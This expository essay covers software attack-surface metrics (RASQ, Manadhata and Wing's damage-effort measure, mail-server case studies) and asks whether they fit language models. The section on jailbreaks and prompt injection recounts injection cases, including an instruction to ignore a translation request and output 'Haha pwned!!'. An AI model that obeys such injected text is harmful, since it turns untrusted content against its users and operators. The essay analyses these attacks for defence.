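# The software attack surface and its application to neural networks

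## What an attack surface is and how language models take input

An attack surface is the set of parts of a computer system that an attacker can use to send data in or take data out. Software engineers have counted, weighted and reduced attack surfaces since 2003. The idea suits ordinary programs well because they take in data at particular places in their code, which an engineer can list. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and AI agents, takes in nearly everything as one stretch of text. Whether the idea also suits language models depends on what each kind of program does with its input.

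### A mail server and its doors

A mail server is a program that moves email between organisations. *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0* (Bernstein, 2007) lists four jobs for it, which are to accept mail from local users, deliver that mail to other sites, accept mail from other sites and deliver it to local users. Anyone on the internet may connect to the server, because it has to accept mail from strangers. The network socket through which a stranger connects is a *channel*. The code that takes the stranger's message off that channel is an *entry point*, and the code that sends mail onward is an *exit point*. The server also keeps messages on disk while they wait for delivery. Strangers wrote these messages, so each is an *untrusted data item*, which means stored data that both the system and an attacker can read or write. The channels, entry points, exit points and untrusted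 data items together make up the server's attack surface, which exists even if the code contains no mistakes.

Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, define a *vulnerability* as an error or weakness in design, implementation or operation, and an *attack* as the means of exploiting one. They also give the first definition a formal version. Let *Beh* stand for every sequence of states and actions that a program can go through. The vulnerabilities then lie in whatever the actual program can do and the intended program could not:

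$$\mathit{Vul} = \mathit{Beh}(\mathit{Actual}) - \mathit{Beh}(\mathit{Intend})$$

One example is a program that should process any input of up to 512 characters and stop with an error message if the input is longer. If the programmer forgets to check the length, an attacker can send a longer input and get the program to run the extra characters as code. The definition assumes that somebody can state the intended behaviour, which is easy for a length check.

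Mail servers have had many such mistakes. Bernstein recounts one that Mark Dowd discovered in 2003 in the Sendmail code that picks an email address out of a message's header. An attacker could gain complete control of the machine just by sending an email.

A case from May 2026 shows how configuration can determine whether a server is open to attack. Exim, another mail server, had a flaw in the code that receives a message body in blocks. If the sender closed the encrypted session halfway through the body and then sent one more unencrypted byte, Exim kept using memory it had already released. According to *CVE-2026-45185*, the entry on the flaw from the Linux distribution Debian, this let an attacker without an account run code on the server. Exim (2026) located the problem in builds of versions 4.97 to 4.99.2 that use the encryption library GnuTLS, and Schlittermann (2026), in *Security Release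 4.99.3*, narrowed it further to servers that offer both encryption on request and transfer in blocks. Two servers could therefore run the same faulty version and only one of them be open to the attack.

### Why Howard wanted less code exposed

The attack-surface idea rests on the observation that nobody can attack a feature that is not running. Michael Howard wrote *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface* (2003) just after his group at Microsoft had finished its security audit of Windows Server 2003. He asked how to protect a product against attacks that nobody had invented yet. Careful programming would not be enough, because programmers make mistakes and many customers never install the patches that correct them. He argued that a product should therefore ship with enough features switched on to be useful and the rest switched off.

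Howard's follow-up the next year, *Attack Surface*, added that code can be perfect only by the standards of its day. Integer overflow attacks, in which a calculation produces a number too large for the memory set aside for it, had been almost unheard of four years earlier but were now popular.

Howard compares software to banks. Every bank is a target, but that doesn't mean every bank has a weakness a robber could use. Exposure is different from weakness, and an engineer can reduce exposure without knowing where the weaknesses are. Howard uses *attack-surface reduction* to mean running less code by default, letting fewer untrusted users reach the code that does run, and limiting the damage when an attack succeeds.

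Microsoft, for example, switched off an old encryption protocol, PCT, in Windows Server 2003 because hardly anyone needed it. When a bug in PCT became known in early 2004, Windows Server 2003 contained the faulty code but was safe by default, while encrypted web servers on Windows 2000 needed the patch urgently. Developers can also reduce the attack surface by limiting who can reach a feature instead of switching it off. The firewall in a 2004 update to Windows XP blocked file and printer sharing between home computers, so Microsoft reopened the ports needed for sharing, but only to machines on the same local network.

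Reducing an attack surface can remove functions that users or other software need. Howard concedes that a computer that ran no code would be extremely secure but not very useful. When Microsoft cut down Internet Explorer on Windows Server 2003, Windows Update stopped working and had to be changed too.

### Privilege and the trusted core

How much damage an attacker can do by taking over a component depends on the component's *privilege*, the authority with which it acts. The Sendmail hole was so serious because it gave the attacker the authority of root, the account that is allowed to do anything on a Unix machine.

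The rule of *least privilege* is older than the idea of an attack surface. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and user should operate with only the privileges the job requires. Much like Howard, they reasoned that no one knows how to build a system without flaws, so designers should at least make the flaws fewer and less serious. Howard applied the rule to a backup tool, which has to be able to read every file on the machine. The Windows account SYSTEM can do that, but it can also restore files, debug other programs and administer the computer, so Howard ran the tool under an account with only the backup privilege.

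The *trusted core* of a system, or trusted computing base, consists of the components whose failure would defeat the system's security. "Trusted" means that everybody has to rely on these components, whether or not they are reliable. In Saltzer and Schroeder's simple model computer, the core includes the supervisor, a program that gives each user's program its own region of memory. If the supervisor assigns the wrong region, one user's program can reach another user's data.

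Bernstein, who wrote the mail server qmail, thinks the goal should be a small trusted core and that least privilege distracts from it. Cutting a program's privileges almost never fixes its holes, and the privileges that remain may be all an attacker needs. Researchers confined the Netscape browser's helper program, which looked up internet addresses, so that it could not touch the disk. A bug still let an attacker take over the helper, falsify the addresses it gave the browser and steal the user's web connections. Bernstein would rather put Sendmail's address-extracting code in a closed box, where it can only read one message and print one string. An attacker who took over that code could make it print a false address, but whoever writes a message already controls the address in it.

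The objection is right that low privilege does not guarantee safety, but low privilege can still limit the damage an attacker does. In 2004, a flaw surfaced in the report viewer Crystal Reports that let attackers read and delete files. On servers where the viewer ran under Microsoft's low-privilege default account, attackers could only read them.

### A language model as a program

A language model is also a program, but nearly all of it consists of *weights*. These are numbers, often many billions of them, that are set during training and normally stay the same while the model is in use. The rest is a comparatively short set of arithmetic instructions for combining the weights with the input. The input is a sequence of *tokens*, which are typically words or pieces of words. Software replaces each token with a number from a fixed list, so the model receives a list of integers, as the programmer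 Simon Willison (2025) points out in *Prompt injection*. The *context window* is the longest such list the model can take. Apart from what training left in the weights, everything that influences the answer has to fit inside it.

Given the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the model computes a probability for every possible next token:

$$p(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) = f_\theta(x_1, \dots, x_n)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $f$ for the recipe. Software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the list and runs $f$ again, until it picks a token that marks the end of the answer. The computation is the same for every input. A mail server, by contrast, has separate code for the header and the encryption handshake, and an engineer can often remove one and keep the other. Different texts activate different parts of a model, but no programmer wrote those parts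 as separate routines, and no routine runs only for text from strangers.

The function also keeps nothing from one call to the next. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the bare model as a "stateless text-completion engine". The software around the model, called the *harness*, provides memory and the means to act. It assembles the model's input, runs its tool calls and returns the results. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents, defines the harness as everything except the model. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) has a stricter definition with four required elements: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; a component that manages what enters and leaves the context window; and controls such as limits and checks. A model together with its harness, tools, data and permissions is a *deployed system*.

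*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes one such loop. The harness first builds a system prompt that includes the agent's role, notes from earlier sessions, instructions for each tool and rules of conduct. It then adds the conversation so far and calls the model. If the output is a final answer, the harness delivers it. If the output names a tool, the harness runs it, appends the result to the conversation and calls the model again. When the text grows too long, the harness compresses it.

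Suppose a small firm has an assistant of this kind, and a secretary asks it to summarise the morning's mail. By the model's second run, the harness has put together a sequence like this:

| Piece, in order | Who wrote it |
|---|---|
| System text with the assistant's role, rules and tool directions | The firm and the makers of the harness |
| Request for a summary | The secretary |
| Call to the mail-reading tool | The model, on its first run |
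| Tool result: the text of the morning's messages | Anyone who sent the firm an email |

The input to $f$ is one list of integers. Harnesses usually put special tokens between pieces of the input to label the role of each, and developers train models to rank the roles, but the labels are tokens in the same list. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, mentions that the input can also include retrieved documents, selected memories and summaries, and *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) allows for images and video.

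### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Willison separates two attacks that people often confuse. In a *jailbreak*, the user attacks the model's training by getting the model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. For example, a model trained never to insult anyone might refuse when a user asks for an insult, but supply one when the same user asks for the lines of a rude innkeeper in a play.

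*Prompt injection* is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if it were an instruction from its user or operator. Willison coined the term in September 2022, after Riley Goodside posted experiments with OpenAI's GPT-3. Goodside asked the model to translate a sentence from English into French. The sentence was itself an instruction to ignore that request and give "Haha pwned!!" as the translation, and the model followed it. It did so again after Goodside added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain tricks.

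This can happen without an attacker. In 2024 a developer built a chatbot that searched the documentation of one of Willison's programs and pasted the closest passages into the prompt, even if none of them was relevant. When the developer asked it for the meaning of life, the search returned a sample command from the release notes for making a model pretend to be a witty gerbil, and the chatbot answered as a gerbil.

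Willison counts an attack as prompt injection only if software has joined trusted text with untrusted text. The harm depends on what the application can do. A translation app that starts to talk like a pirate harms nobody, but an assistant with access to email might forward the company's sales figures to a stranger.

The name "prompt injection" alludes to SQL injection, an old attack on websites that paste a visitor's input into a database command. If, instead of a username, a visitor enters a closing quotation mark and a command to delete the table of users, the database deletes the table. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the input separately, so that the database doesn't run the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that language models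 may never have an equivalent fix, because a model only predicts the next token and does not distinguish data from instructions.

Willison had tried the obvious substitute in 2023, which was to put delimiters around the untrusted text and tell the model to summarise whatever was between them. The text was a passage about owls that ended with a ready-made summary and a request for a poem about a panda. The model wrote the poem, even though the delimiters were intact.

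An engineer can list a mail server's entry points: its ports, commands and optional features. Turning off the option to transfer mail in blocks removes one of them, and the mail still arrives. The harness around a language model is an ordinary program with similar entry points, but the firm's rules, the secretary's request and the stranger's email then all go into the same list of tokens and through the same function. In 2003, Howard mentioned that a manufacturer could cheat in a similar way by routing many functions through a single entry point, which would distort the count, though Howard hoped engineers wouldn't do this. A language model takes all its input as text through one entry point by design, which leaves open the question of what an engineer can count.

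## Measuring a program's attack surface

On an ordinary computer, an engineer can count open sockets, running services, user accounts and files that anyone can change. Turning these counts into a number that helps someone choose between two versions of a program is harder. Michael Howard, Jeannette Wing and another colleague did this for Windows in 2003 by adding up weighted features. Wing and Pratyusa Manadhata then developed a method that doesn't need a list of Windows features and also works on mail servers, file servers and business software.

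### Howard's quotient for Windows

In 2003, people could compare the security of two programs by counting the bugs in their code or how often each program appeared in public security bulletins. Howard and colleagues found problems with both measures. A bug count leaves out undiscovered bugs and gives harmless and disastrous bugs equal weight. A bulletin count doesn't reflect how the owner has set up a particular machine.

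Counting bugs misses the number of ways an attacker can reach each one. For example, a Microsoft bulletin from February 2002 described a single flaw in the Windows component that displays web pages. An attacker could reach it through the browser, by waiting for the victim to visit a website, or through the mail program Outlook Express, by sending the victim a formatted email. A user could close the email route by having Outlook Express treat incoming messages as restricted content.

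Howard therefore counted the features that attackers had often used, which he called *attack vectors*. He started with 17 of them. Wing and Jon Pincus noticed that the list had no scripting engines, which run small programs embedded in web pages and emails, and added three. Each feature has a weight that reflects how likely attackers are to use it:

| Feature found on the machine | Weight | Additions |
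|---|---|---|
| Open network socket | 1.0 | |
| Endpoint for remote procedure calls, through which other machines can run a routine | 0.9 | |
| Named pipe, a channel between programs | 0.8 | |
| Service, a program that runs in the background | 0.4 | 0.8 if it starts by default; 0.9 if it runs as administrator |
| User account | 0.7 | 0.9 if it has administrator rights; 0.9 if it is a guest account |
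| File that everybody may change | 0.7 | |
| Web page that runs a program on the server | 0.6 | |
| Scripting engine | 1.0 for each of two applications that use it | |

The *Relative Attack Surface Quotient*, or RASQ, is a sum, despite its name. If $t$ runs over the types of feature, $n_t$ is the number of features of that type on the machine and $\omega$ is the weight, then

$$\mathit{RASQ} = \sum_{t} \sum_{i=1}^{n_t} \omega(t_i)$$

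A service that starts by default and runs as administrator adds 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2.1 to the sum, and the socket it listens on adds 1.0. Moving the service to an ordinary account lowers its share to 1.2. Disabling it removes both the service and the socket from the sum. Howard based the weights on his knowledge of Windows. Named pipes, for example, have a slightly lower weight than sockets because strangers on the internet usually cannot reach them.

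To check the quotient, Howard and colleagues measured machines before and after an administrator followed Microsoft's security checklist for the web server. The checklist includes disabling services, removing unnecessary accounts and tightening file permissions. The quotient fell from 598.3 to 395.4 for Windows NT 4.0 with its web server, and from 342.2 to 305.1 for Windows 2000. Some drop was inevitable because the checklist removes things that the quotient counts. Better evidence came from the Code Red worm, which spread through Microsoft's web server but did not affect machines in the locked-down configuration.

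The RASQ also fits the experience of people who ran a web server without choosing to. Windows 2000 had its web server on by default, and when the Code Red and Nimda worms arrived, many owners, including one of the three researchers, did not know they were running one. Installing a web server raised the RASQ steeply on Windows NT 4.0, which came without one, but switching it on raised the RASQ only slightly on Windows Server 2003.

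### Adding sockets to accounts

Howard and colleagues warned against taking the total too seriously, because it adds together different kinds of things, such as sockets, accounts and files. For example, open sockets and dynamic web handlers both have a weight of 1.0, so a machine with ten open sockets and no handlers gets the same total as one with no open sockets and ten handlers. The two machines face different dangers and need different remedies. The researchers preferred to compare one kind of feature at a time and to say, for instance, that a version is safer because fewer services run by default.

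The sum also treats each kind of feature separately, which loses information about how they connect. A socket counts 1.0 whether the service behind it runs as administrator or as an ordinary user, and whether the socket carries one simple protocol or several complicated ones. Port 80 gets no extra weight, even though web servers listen there and attackers routinely check it.

A RASQ figure describes one configuration of one machine. If the vendor ships a system with most features off, the owner can turn them on until the system is as exposed as its predecessor. The lower figure reflects the exposure of users in general only if most owners keep the default settings.

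Howard and colleagues called it a big mistake to compare a figure for Windows with one for Linux and declare a winner, because the two systems have different attack vectors and face different threats. The method was awkward to apply even to Linux alone. In *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, Manadhata and Wing (2011) describe trying it on three versions of Red Hat Linux and one of Debian. They drew up 14 attack vectors from public security bulletins, but found no systematic way to weight them, so they gave each the same weight. Debian scored better, in line with its reputation. But somebody without Howard's expertise could not have repeated his work on a new system, and a list based on past attacks might miss features that attackers had not yet tried.

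### Entry points in place of attack vectors

Manadhata and Wing dropped the list of attack vectors and looked for the places where data cross a program's boundary. They treat a program as a collection of *methods*, which are named routines in its code. A method is a *direct entry point` if it gets data from outside the program. It may be called with data by a user or another program, read a stored file, or call another program and receive an answer. A method is an *indirect entry point* if it gets such data from another method inside the program. When someone logs in to a web server, the method that accepts the password is a direct entry point, and the method that checks it is an indirect one.

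Exit points are the equivalent for data leaving the program. A method that writes text to a log file is a direct exit point, and a method that passes the text to the first method is an indirect one.

The attack surface of a program is then a triple

$$\langle M, C, I \rangle$$

in which $M$ holds the entry and exit points, $C$ the channels and $I$ the untrusted data items. Only data that survive from one run of the program to the next belong in $I$. A message that arrives and is gone again needs no separate entry, because the method that receives it is already in $M$. The triple depends on the program's environment, which consists of the attacker, the stored data and the other programs it deals with.

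One attack surface is larger than another if its three sets contain everything in the other's and at least one more item. Many pairs of programs cannot be ranked this way. For example, if two mail servers each have a feature that the other lacks, neither has the larger attack surface.

Where one surface is larger, Manadhata and Wing can prove something about attacks. They call any sequence of steps a *potential attack* if the program takes in or sends out data somewhere in it. Their Theorem 1 concerns two programs $A$ and $B$ in the same environment, facing the same attacker and alike in everything that is not part of the attack surface. If $A$ has the larger attack surface, then

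$$\mathit{attacks}(A) \supset \mathit{attacks}(B)$$

The symbol means that every potential attack on $B$ is also a potential attack on $A$, and that $A$ has at least one more.

To see why, suppose that $A$ has all the methods of $B$ plus an extra one, $m$. Any sequence of steps possible with $B$ is then also possible with $A$. Because $m$ is an entry or exit point, data can pass between it and the outside, possibly through another method. At least one sequence possible with $A$ therefore includes $m$, and $B$ has no such sequence. The argument for an extra channel is similar. Every channel leads to some method, and $B$ cannot run a method that depends on a channel it lacks, so the extra channel gives $A$ an extra method. The same reasoning applies to extra data items.

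The theorem applies when a new version of a program keeps everything in the old version and adds a feature. It does not apply when developers replace one feature with another, or to many security improvements. A new password check, for instance, adds to $M$ because it is itself an indirect entry point, but it makes the methods behind it harder to reach. The two versions then differ in more than their attack surfaces, which violates the theorem's condition that everything else be equal.

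"Potential attack" is a broad term here that includes even the sequence of inputs and outputs an honest customer produces by logging in and reading a message. The theorem shows that extra entry points give an attacker more things to try, but not that any of them would work.

### Damage divided by effort

Manadhata and Wing weight each method, channel and data item by its *damage-effort ratio*, the harm it allows divided by the effort an attacker needs to reach it. They use weights because a plain count would treat a method that runs as root the same as one that can only change a single user's settings.

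The estimate of harm for a method is based on its privilege, because an attacker who takes over the method gains that privilege. For a channel, it depends on the protocol, since a plain network socket accepts any bytes while an endpoint for remote procedure calls is more restrictive. For a data item, it depends on the type, since a file can contain a program but an entry in the Windows registry, a database of settings, cannot. Effort depends in all three cases on the access rights an attacker must first acquire, so a method that anyone can call before logging in takes the least effort.

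If $\mathit{der}$ is the damage-effort ratio, the measure of the attack surface consists of three sums:

$$\left\langle \sum_{m \in M} \mathit{der}(m),\ \sum_{c \in C} \mathit{der}(c),\ \sum_{d \in I} \mathit{der}(d) \right\rangle$$

An engineer has to rank the privilege levels and then assign each one a numeric value in proportion to its potential for harm, so a level with three times the potential gets a value three times as high. Manadhata and Wing admit that the choice of values is subjective and that they cannot automate it.

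The sums resemble an ordinary estimate of risk, which multiplies the probability of each bad event by its consequences and adds up the results. The probability for a method would be the chance that it contains a flaw an attacker can exploit, but Manadhata and Wing set it to 1 for every method. They reason that nobody can estimate it well, and that a method with no known flaw today may be found to have one later. Two programs with the same methods, privileges and access rules therefore get the same result, even if one was written more carefully.

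A second theorem covers the weights. If the developers raise a method's privilege or make it easier to reach, and change nothing else, every potential attack on the old version is also a potential attack on the new one. This is weaker than Theorem 1, because the new version need not have any additional attacks. The proof compares the two versions method by method, so it does not justify comparing totals in general.

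Manadhata and Wing give a counterexample to their own measure. One program has 1,000 entry points, each with a ratio of 1, and another has a single entry point with a ratio of 999. The first program has the larger total, but most people would consider it safer because no single break-in does much harm. Manadhata and Wing respond that engineers should compare only similar programs, whose ratios will not differ so much.

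### Courier against Cyrus

In *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007) tried the method on Courier-IMAP 4.0.1 and Cyrus 2.2.10, two programs that let people read email stored on a server. Courier-IMAP had about 33,000 lines of relevant code and Cyrus had about 34,000.

The researchers first found the program's entry and exit points. C programs normally read and write data by calling standard library routines, so the researchers looked for every method that called one. They then marked where in the code the program changes its privilege and where it checks the user's password. They assumed that anyone could reach a method that runs before the password check, but that an attacker would need a login to reach the rest. Software traced which methods call which and sorted them into groups. The researchers counted a method twice if it could run under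 two sets of conditions.

For privilege, the researchers gave root a value of 5 and an ordinary logged-in user a value of 3. Cyrus does all its work under a special account that can read everybody's mail, and they gave this account a 4. For effort, they set no login at 1, an ordinary login at 3 and an administrator's login at 4. The direct entry and exit points of the two servers then add up as follows:

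| Server | Runs with the privilege of | Access needed | Entry and exit points | Ratio | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | root | none | 45 | 5/1 | 225.00 |
| Courier | root | login | 31 | 5/3 | 51.67 |
| Courier | logged-in user | login | 141 | 3/3 | 141.00 |
| Cyrus | special account | none | 33 | 4/1 | 132.00 |
| Cyrus | special account | anonymous | 33 | 4/1 | 132.00 |
| Cyrus | special account | login | 33 | 4/3 | 44.00 |
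| Cyrus | special account | administrator | 35 | 4/4 | 35.00 |

The sum for Courier is

$$45 \times \tfrac{5}{1} + 31 \times \tfrac{5}{3} + 141 \times \tfrac{3}{3} = 417.67$$

and the sum for Cyrus is 343.00. More than half of Courier's total comes from the 45 entry and exit points that run as root before anyone has logged in, although they make up only about a fifth of the list. If Courier ran these 45 with an ordinary user's privilege, they would contribute 135 instead of 225, and the total would fall to 327.67, below that of Cyrus. An engineer who wanted to improve Courier would know where to begin.

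Cyrus, however, scores higher than Courier on channels. Both servers open a socket for ordinary connections, another for encrypted connections and a third that only programs on the same machine can reach. The first two count 1 each and the local one counts 1/4, which gives Courier 2.25. Cyrus has one more network socket, through which users edit the rules that sort their mail, so it scores 3.25. For stored data, Courier scores 72.13 and Cyrus 66.50, largely because Courier uses slightly more files that everybody can read or write.

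Manadhata and colleagues do not add the three figures together. An administrator who fears that an attacker will gain control of the machine should look at the methods and choose Cyrus, while one who wants as few open ports as possible should choose Courier.

All these figures are probably too low. The researchers found no tool that could follow data from one method to the next, so the method totals leave out indirect entry points. They identified channels and files by watching the servers run in their default setup, which could miss files that a server rarely opens.

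The choice of values can also decide the outcome. Manadhata and colleagues compared two file-transfer servers, ProFTPD and Wu-FTPD, which had 107 and 109 direct entry and exit points. They kept the ranking of privileges and access rights the same but changed the distances between the values:

| Privilege values, lowest to highest | Access values, lowest to highest | ProFTPD | Wu-FTPD |
|---|---|---|---|
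| 3, 5, 7 | 1, 18, 35 | 349.7 | 444.6 |
| 3, 20, 37 | 1, 7, 13 | 1785.3 | 1672.1 |

ProFTPD looks safer than Wu-FTPD with the first set of values but less safe with the second. ProFTPD runs some of its code under a special account that can reach every file on the server, while Wu-FTPD has no such account. Raising the value of the middle privilege level therefore increases only ProFTPD's measured attack surface. Courier, by contrast, looks less safe than Cyrus under almost any values because it has many more entry and exit points.

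The researchers recommend moderate differences between the values assigned to privilege levels, so that both privilege and access affect the result. This is sensible advice for using the formula, but it doesn't establish how much more harm an attacker could do with root than with an ordinary account. When two programs have similar numbers of entry points, their ranking depends on the engineer's estimate of that difference.

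### Programs with one privilege level or no source code

The programs that large companies use to run their business are much larger than mail servers. Manadhata and Wing worked with SAP, which makes such programs, and measured three versions of a core component written in Java. All the code ran at one privilege level, so they could not use privilege to tell dangerous methods from harmless ones. Instead, they weighted each method by the source of its input.

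The results agreed with what people at SAP already believed about the three versions. The case shows that an engineer can replace privilege with another property if privilege is the same everywhere, but doing so changes what the number means. Privilege describes what an attacker gets by taking over a method, while the source of input has more to do with how the attacker's data reach the method. A figure from SAP's software therefore cannot be compared with one from a mail server, even though the same formula produced both.

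Testers of websites often have no source code to search. *Quantifying the Attack Surface of a Web Application* (Heumann, Keller and Türpe) presents a measure based on what a visitor can observe. The tester uses every function of the site with a clean browser and records features such as forms, file uploads, cookies and scripts loaded from other sites. This produces 22 numbers, and the overall score is the square root of the sum of their squares. The site gaos.org scored 14.63, and the music site last.fm, which is larger, scored 35.74.

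Squaring gives the largest items much more influence. The option to upload files has a weight of 8, so it contributes 64 of the 214 points under the square root for gaos.org, while a web form, with a weight of 1, contributes only 1. The weights are the researchers' estimates, and they wrote that later versions should use weights tested against experience. Two programs for sharing documents, BSCW and cFolders, received the same score, which suggests that the measure is too coarse to distinguish between similar programs.

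### Bulletins, administrators and patches

To test their formula against evidence from outside the model, Manadhata and his colleagues examined 110 Microsoft security bulletins published between January 2004 and February 2006. Some bulletins covered several flaws, or rated the same flaw differently for different versions of Windows, so the researchers obtained 202 observations. All 202 involved a method, 170 a channel and 108 a stored data item. The figure for methods means little, because any flaw in a program's code must be in some method. The other two figures show that attackers would regularly need channels and stored data as well.

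The team then found that privilege and access rights were related to Microsoft's severity rating for each flaw, which ranges from low to critical. In their statistical model, each additional point of privilege multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 2.6, and each additional point of required access cut them by a little over 40 percent. But Microsoft bases its ratings on the impact of an attack and the difficulty of carrying it out, which are nearly the same as damage and effort. The result therefore shows that the chosen properties match the judgement of Microsoft's experts, but it doesn't show what attackers do.

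The researchers also surveyed 20 experienced Linux administrators by email. Nineteen agreed that the measure should include methods, 19 agreed on channels, and 17 agreed on data. Only 14 agreed that the damage-effort ratio indicates how likely attackers are to use something, while four disagreed and two were neutral.

The administrators were most divided on whether a channel's protocol indicates how much damage the channel allows. Nine agreed, five disagreed and six were neutral. When asked the same about a data item's type, nine agreed, one disagreed and ten were neutral. The dissenters argued that the damage depends on the method that processes the incoming data, so a file is no more attractive to an attacker than a cookie. This is a good objection, because the same message can be harmless or ruinous depending on the privilege of the code that reads it. Manadhata and colleagues suggested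 that engineers might give every channel and data item a damage value of 1, as the researchers had done for Courier and Cyrus.

Another test used patches. A patch that removes a flaw makes a program safer, so it should lower the measure if the measure reflects risk. Manadhata and Wing report that most of the patches they examined in open-source programs, including Firefox and ProFTPD, did lower it. But a patch that adds a missing length check, for example, can remove a serious flaw without lowering the measure, because it leaves the method's privilege and access rules unchanged.

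The Sasser worm attacked Windows machines through a routine that other computers could call over the network and that failed to handle overlong input safely. On Windows 2000 and Windows XP, anyone could call the routine. Microsoft had restricted it to local administrators in Windows Server 2003 as part of its work on reducing the attack surface, and Sasser did not affect that version. In terms of the ratio, the restriction raised the effort without changing the damage. Manadhata and colleagues report that a similar restriction kept the Zotob worm out of Windows XP and Windows Server 2003.

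These cases show that the mechanism can work against a real attack, but not how often it does, because the researchers chose them as successes and did not compare them with worms that got through anyway.

### Crash reports from Windows 8

In *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* (2015), an independent team, Theisen, Herzig and colleagues, found a way to test whether flaws are concentrated in the code that outsiders can reach. When a program crashes, the operating system can record a *stack trace*, a list of the routines that were running and which had called which. The team reasoned that code in such a trace must be on a path that users can reach, unless faulty hardware caused the crash. The traces also include routines deep inside the system, so they capture indirect entry points that Manadhata's team could not trace automatically.

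Theisen and colleagues listed every program file that appeared in a set of Windows 8 crash reports. These files made up 48.4 percent of the total but contained 94.6 percent of the known vulnerabilities, so a security team could examine them first.

The team also had crashes from *fuzzing*, in which testers feed a program random or deliberately malformed input. These crashes involved 32 files, or 0.9 percent of those shipped, which contained 14.9 percent of the known vulnerabilities. This small set had far more vulnerabilities per file than the larger set from crashes in ordinary use, but it missed most of the vulnerabilities in the system.

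This is stronger evidence than the opinions of administrators, but it is biased. Researchers and attackers tend to find flaws in heavily used code, which also appears in many crash reports. Flaws in the half of Windows with few or no crash reports may have gone unnoticed. The study also covered only one operating system. A change of settings could expose code that no user had been able to reach before.

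The fact that outsiders can reach a file also doesn't show that the file has a flaw. Theisen and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict which files contained vulnerabilities, using features such as size, complexity and how often programmers had changed them. On all the program files, the model found 7 percent of the vulnerable ones. When the researchers confined it to the attack surface, it found 10 percent. For individual source code files, the share rose from 2 to 5 percent. In each case, at least half of the model's warnings were correct, but it missed at least 90 percent of the vulnerable files.

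### Which flaws attackers use

Manadhata and Wing assumed that every method has an exploitable flaw, but attackers exploit only a minority of known flaws. According to OODA Loop's *Only 5.5% of all vulnerabilities are ever exploited in the wild* (2019), attackers exploited 4,183 of the 76,000 flaws disclosed between 2009 and 2018. Allodi (2018), in *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk*, cites a higher estimate of about 15 percent, with a falling share among recent flaws. The percentages depend on which products researchers study and which attacks they can detect, but in both estimates most known flaws go unused.

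Attacks are also spread very unevenly across flaws. Allodi describes a study of about 20 *zero-day* flaws, which attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about them. Two of these flaws were used in millions of attacks, and most of the others in only a few dozen. Adding up damage-effort ratios cannot reproduce this pattern, because each entry point adds a fixed amount to the total however often attackers use it.

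In *Some Vulnerabilities Are Different Than Others*, Nayak, Marino and colleagues used reports from security software on more than six million computers to study which flaws attackers exploited. Attackers had exploited no more than 35 percent of the published flaws in any product studied. The researchers argue that counts of flaws and measurements of the attack surface both give an incomplete picture, partly because other protections make some flaws hard to exploit. They also measured the part of the attack surface that attackers used, which tended to shrink in newer versions of a product and on computers whose owners upgraded quickly.

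An entry point with a high ratio is useful to criminals only if they have found a flaw behind it, and working attacks can be scarce even for criminals with money. Dumitraș (2014), one of the researchers on that study, recalls that in 2013 the creator of Blackhole, a ready-made kit for breaking into computers, advertised a $100,000 budget for buying zero-day attacks.

Field data gives some support for weighing damage against effort. In *Attack Potential in Impact and Complexity*, Allodi and Massacci (2017) examined attacks recorded by the security company Symantec and found a trade-off between the impact of a flaw and the complexity of exploiting it. They used this to estimate how many attacks a flaw would attract. However, their estimate starts from an already discovered flaw. Complexity also covers more than the access rights in Manadhata and Wing's ratio, since an attack on a method that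 needs no login can still take months of expert work.

A higher figure on Manadhata and Wing's measure means that an attacker can probably exploit any flaws the program has with less effort, or do more harm with them. The measure is not meant to predict how many flaws a program has or how many attacks it will suffer. Manadhata and Wing write that a program can have a large attack surface and few vulnerabilities, or the reverse. The figure does not account for the attacker's skill or budget, and it reflects technical damage, such as control of a machine, rather than the money a company would lose. It also leaves out *side-channel attacks*, in which someone learns a secret from, say, the time a computation takes, without using any of the program's entry or exit points.

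## Applying the software metric to a bare language model

Suppose a website has a text box where visitors can type to a language model and get an answer. The model has no tools, no access to files and no record of earlier visits. To measure this program's attack surface with Manadhata and Wing's metric, an engineer needs to list its methods, channels and stored data.

The list of methods has one item, the function $f$, which takes in the visitor's tokens and gives tokens back. The list of channels also has one item, a network socket. The list of stored data is empty, because visitors cannot change the weights and the model keeps nothing between calls. With the values that Manadhata and colleagues used for mail servers, an ordinary account has a privilege of 3 and access without a login has an effort of 1, so the measure is

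$$\left\langle \tfrac{3}{1},\ 1,\ 0 \right\rangle$$

The mail server Courier scored 417.67, 2.25 and 72.13 on the same three sums, so the model looks far safer than a mail server.

The three numbers do not depend on how the model behaves. They stay the same whether a developer trains the model to refuse requests for help with weapons or undoes that training. They would stay the same even if the developer replaced every weight with a random number and the model produced only gibberish. Mail servers have a milder version of this problem, since adding a missing length check does not change their numbers either. But mail servers differ in their features, so an engineer can still use the metric to compare them, while bare models behind a text box all get the same score.

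The 3 for privilege is also misleading. A visitor who jailbreaks the model gets text that the developers did not want it to produce, but does not take over the account the program runs under. The program still does the same arithmetic.

### Comparing two versions of a model

Manadhata and Wing proved that the version of a program with the larger attack surface allows more attacks, assuming the two versions are otherwise alike. That assumption is approximately true when programmers add a feature to a mail server and leave most of the old code alone. But further training can change every weight in a language model, and a model trained from scratch has entirely new weights.

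Suppose the new version of a model accepts images as well as text. The theorem does not apply, despite the extra entry point, because the weights that process text have changed too. The new version may answer a question that the old one refused, or refuse one that the old one answered, so an engineer cannot tell from the extra entry point which version is easier to attack.

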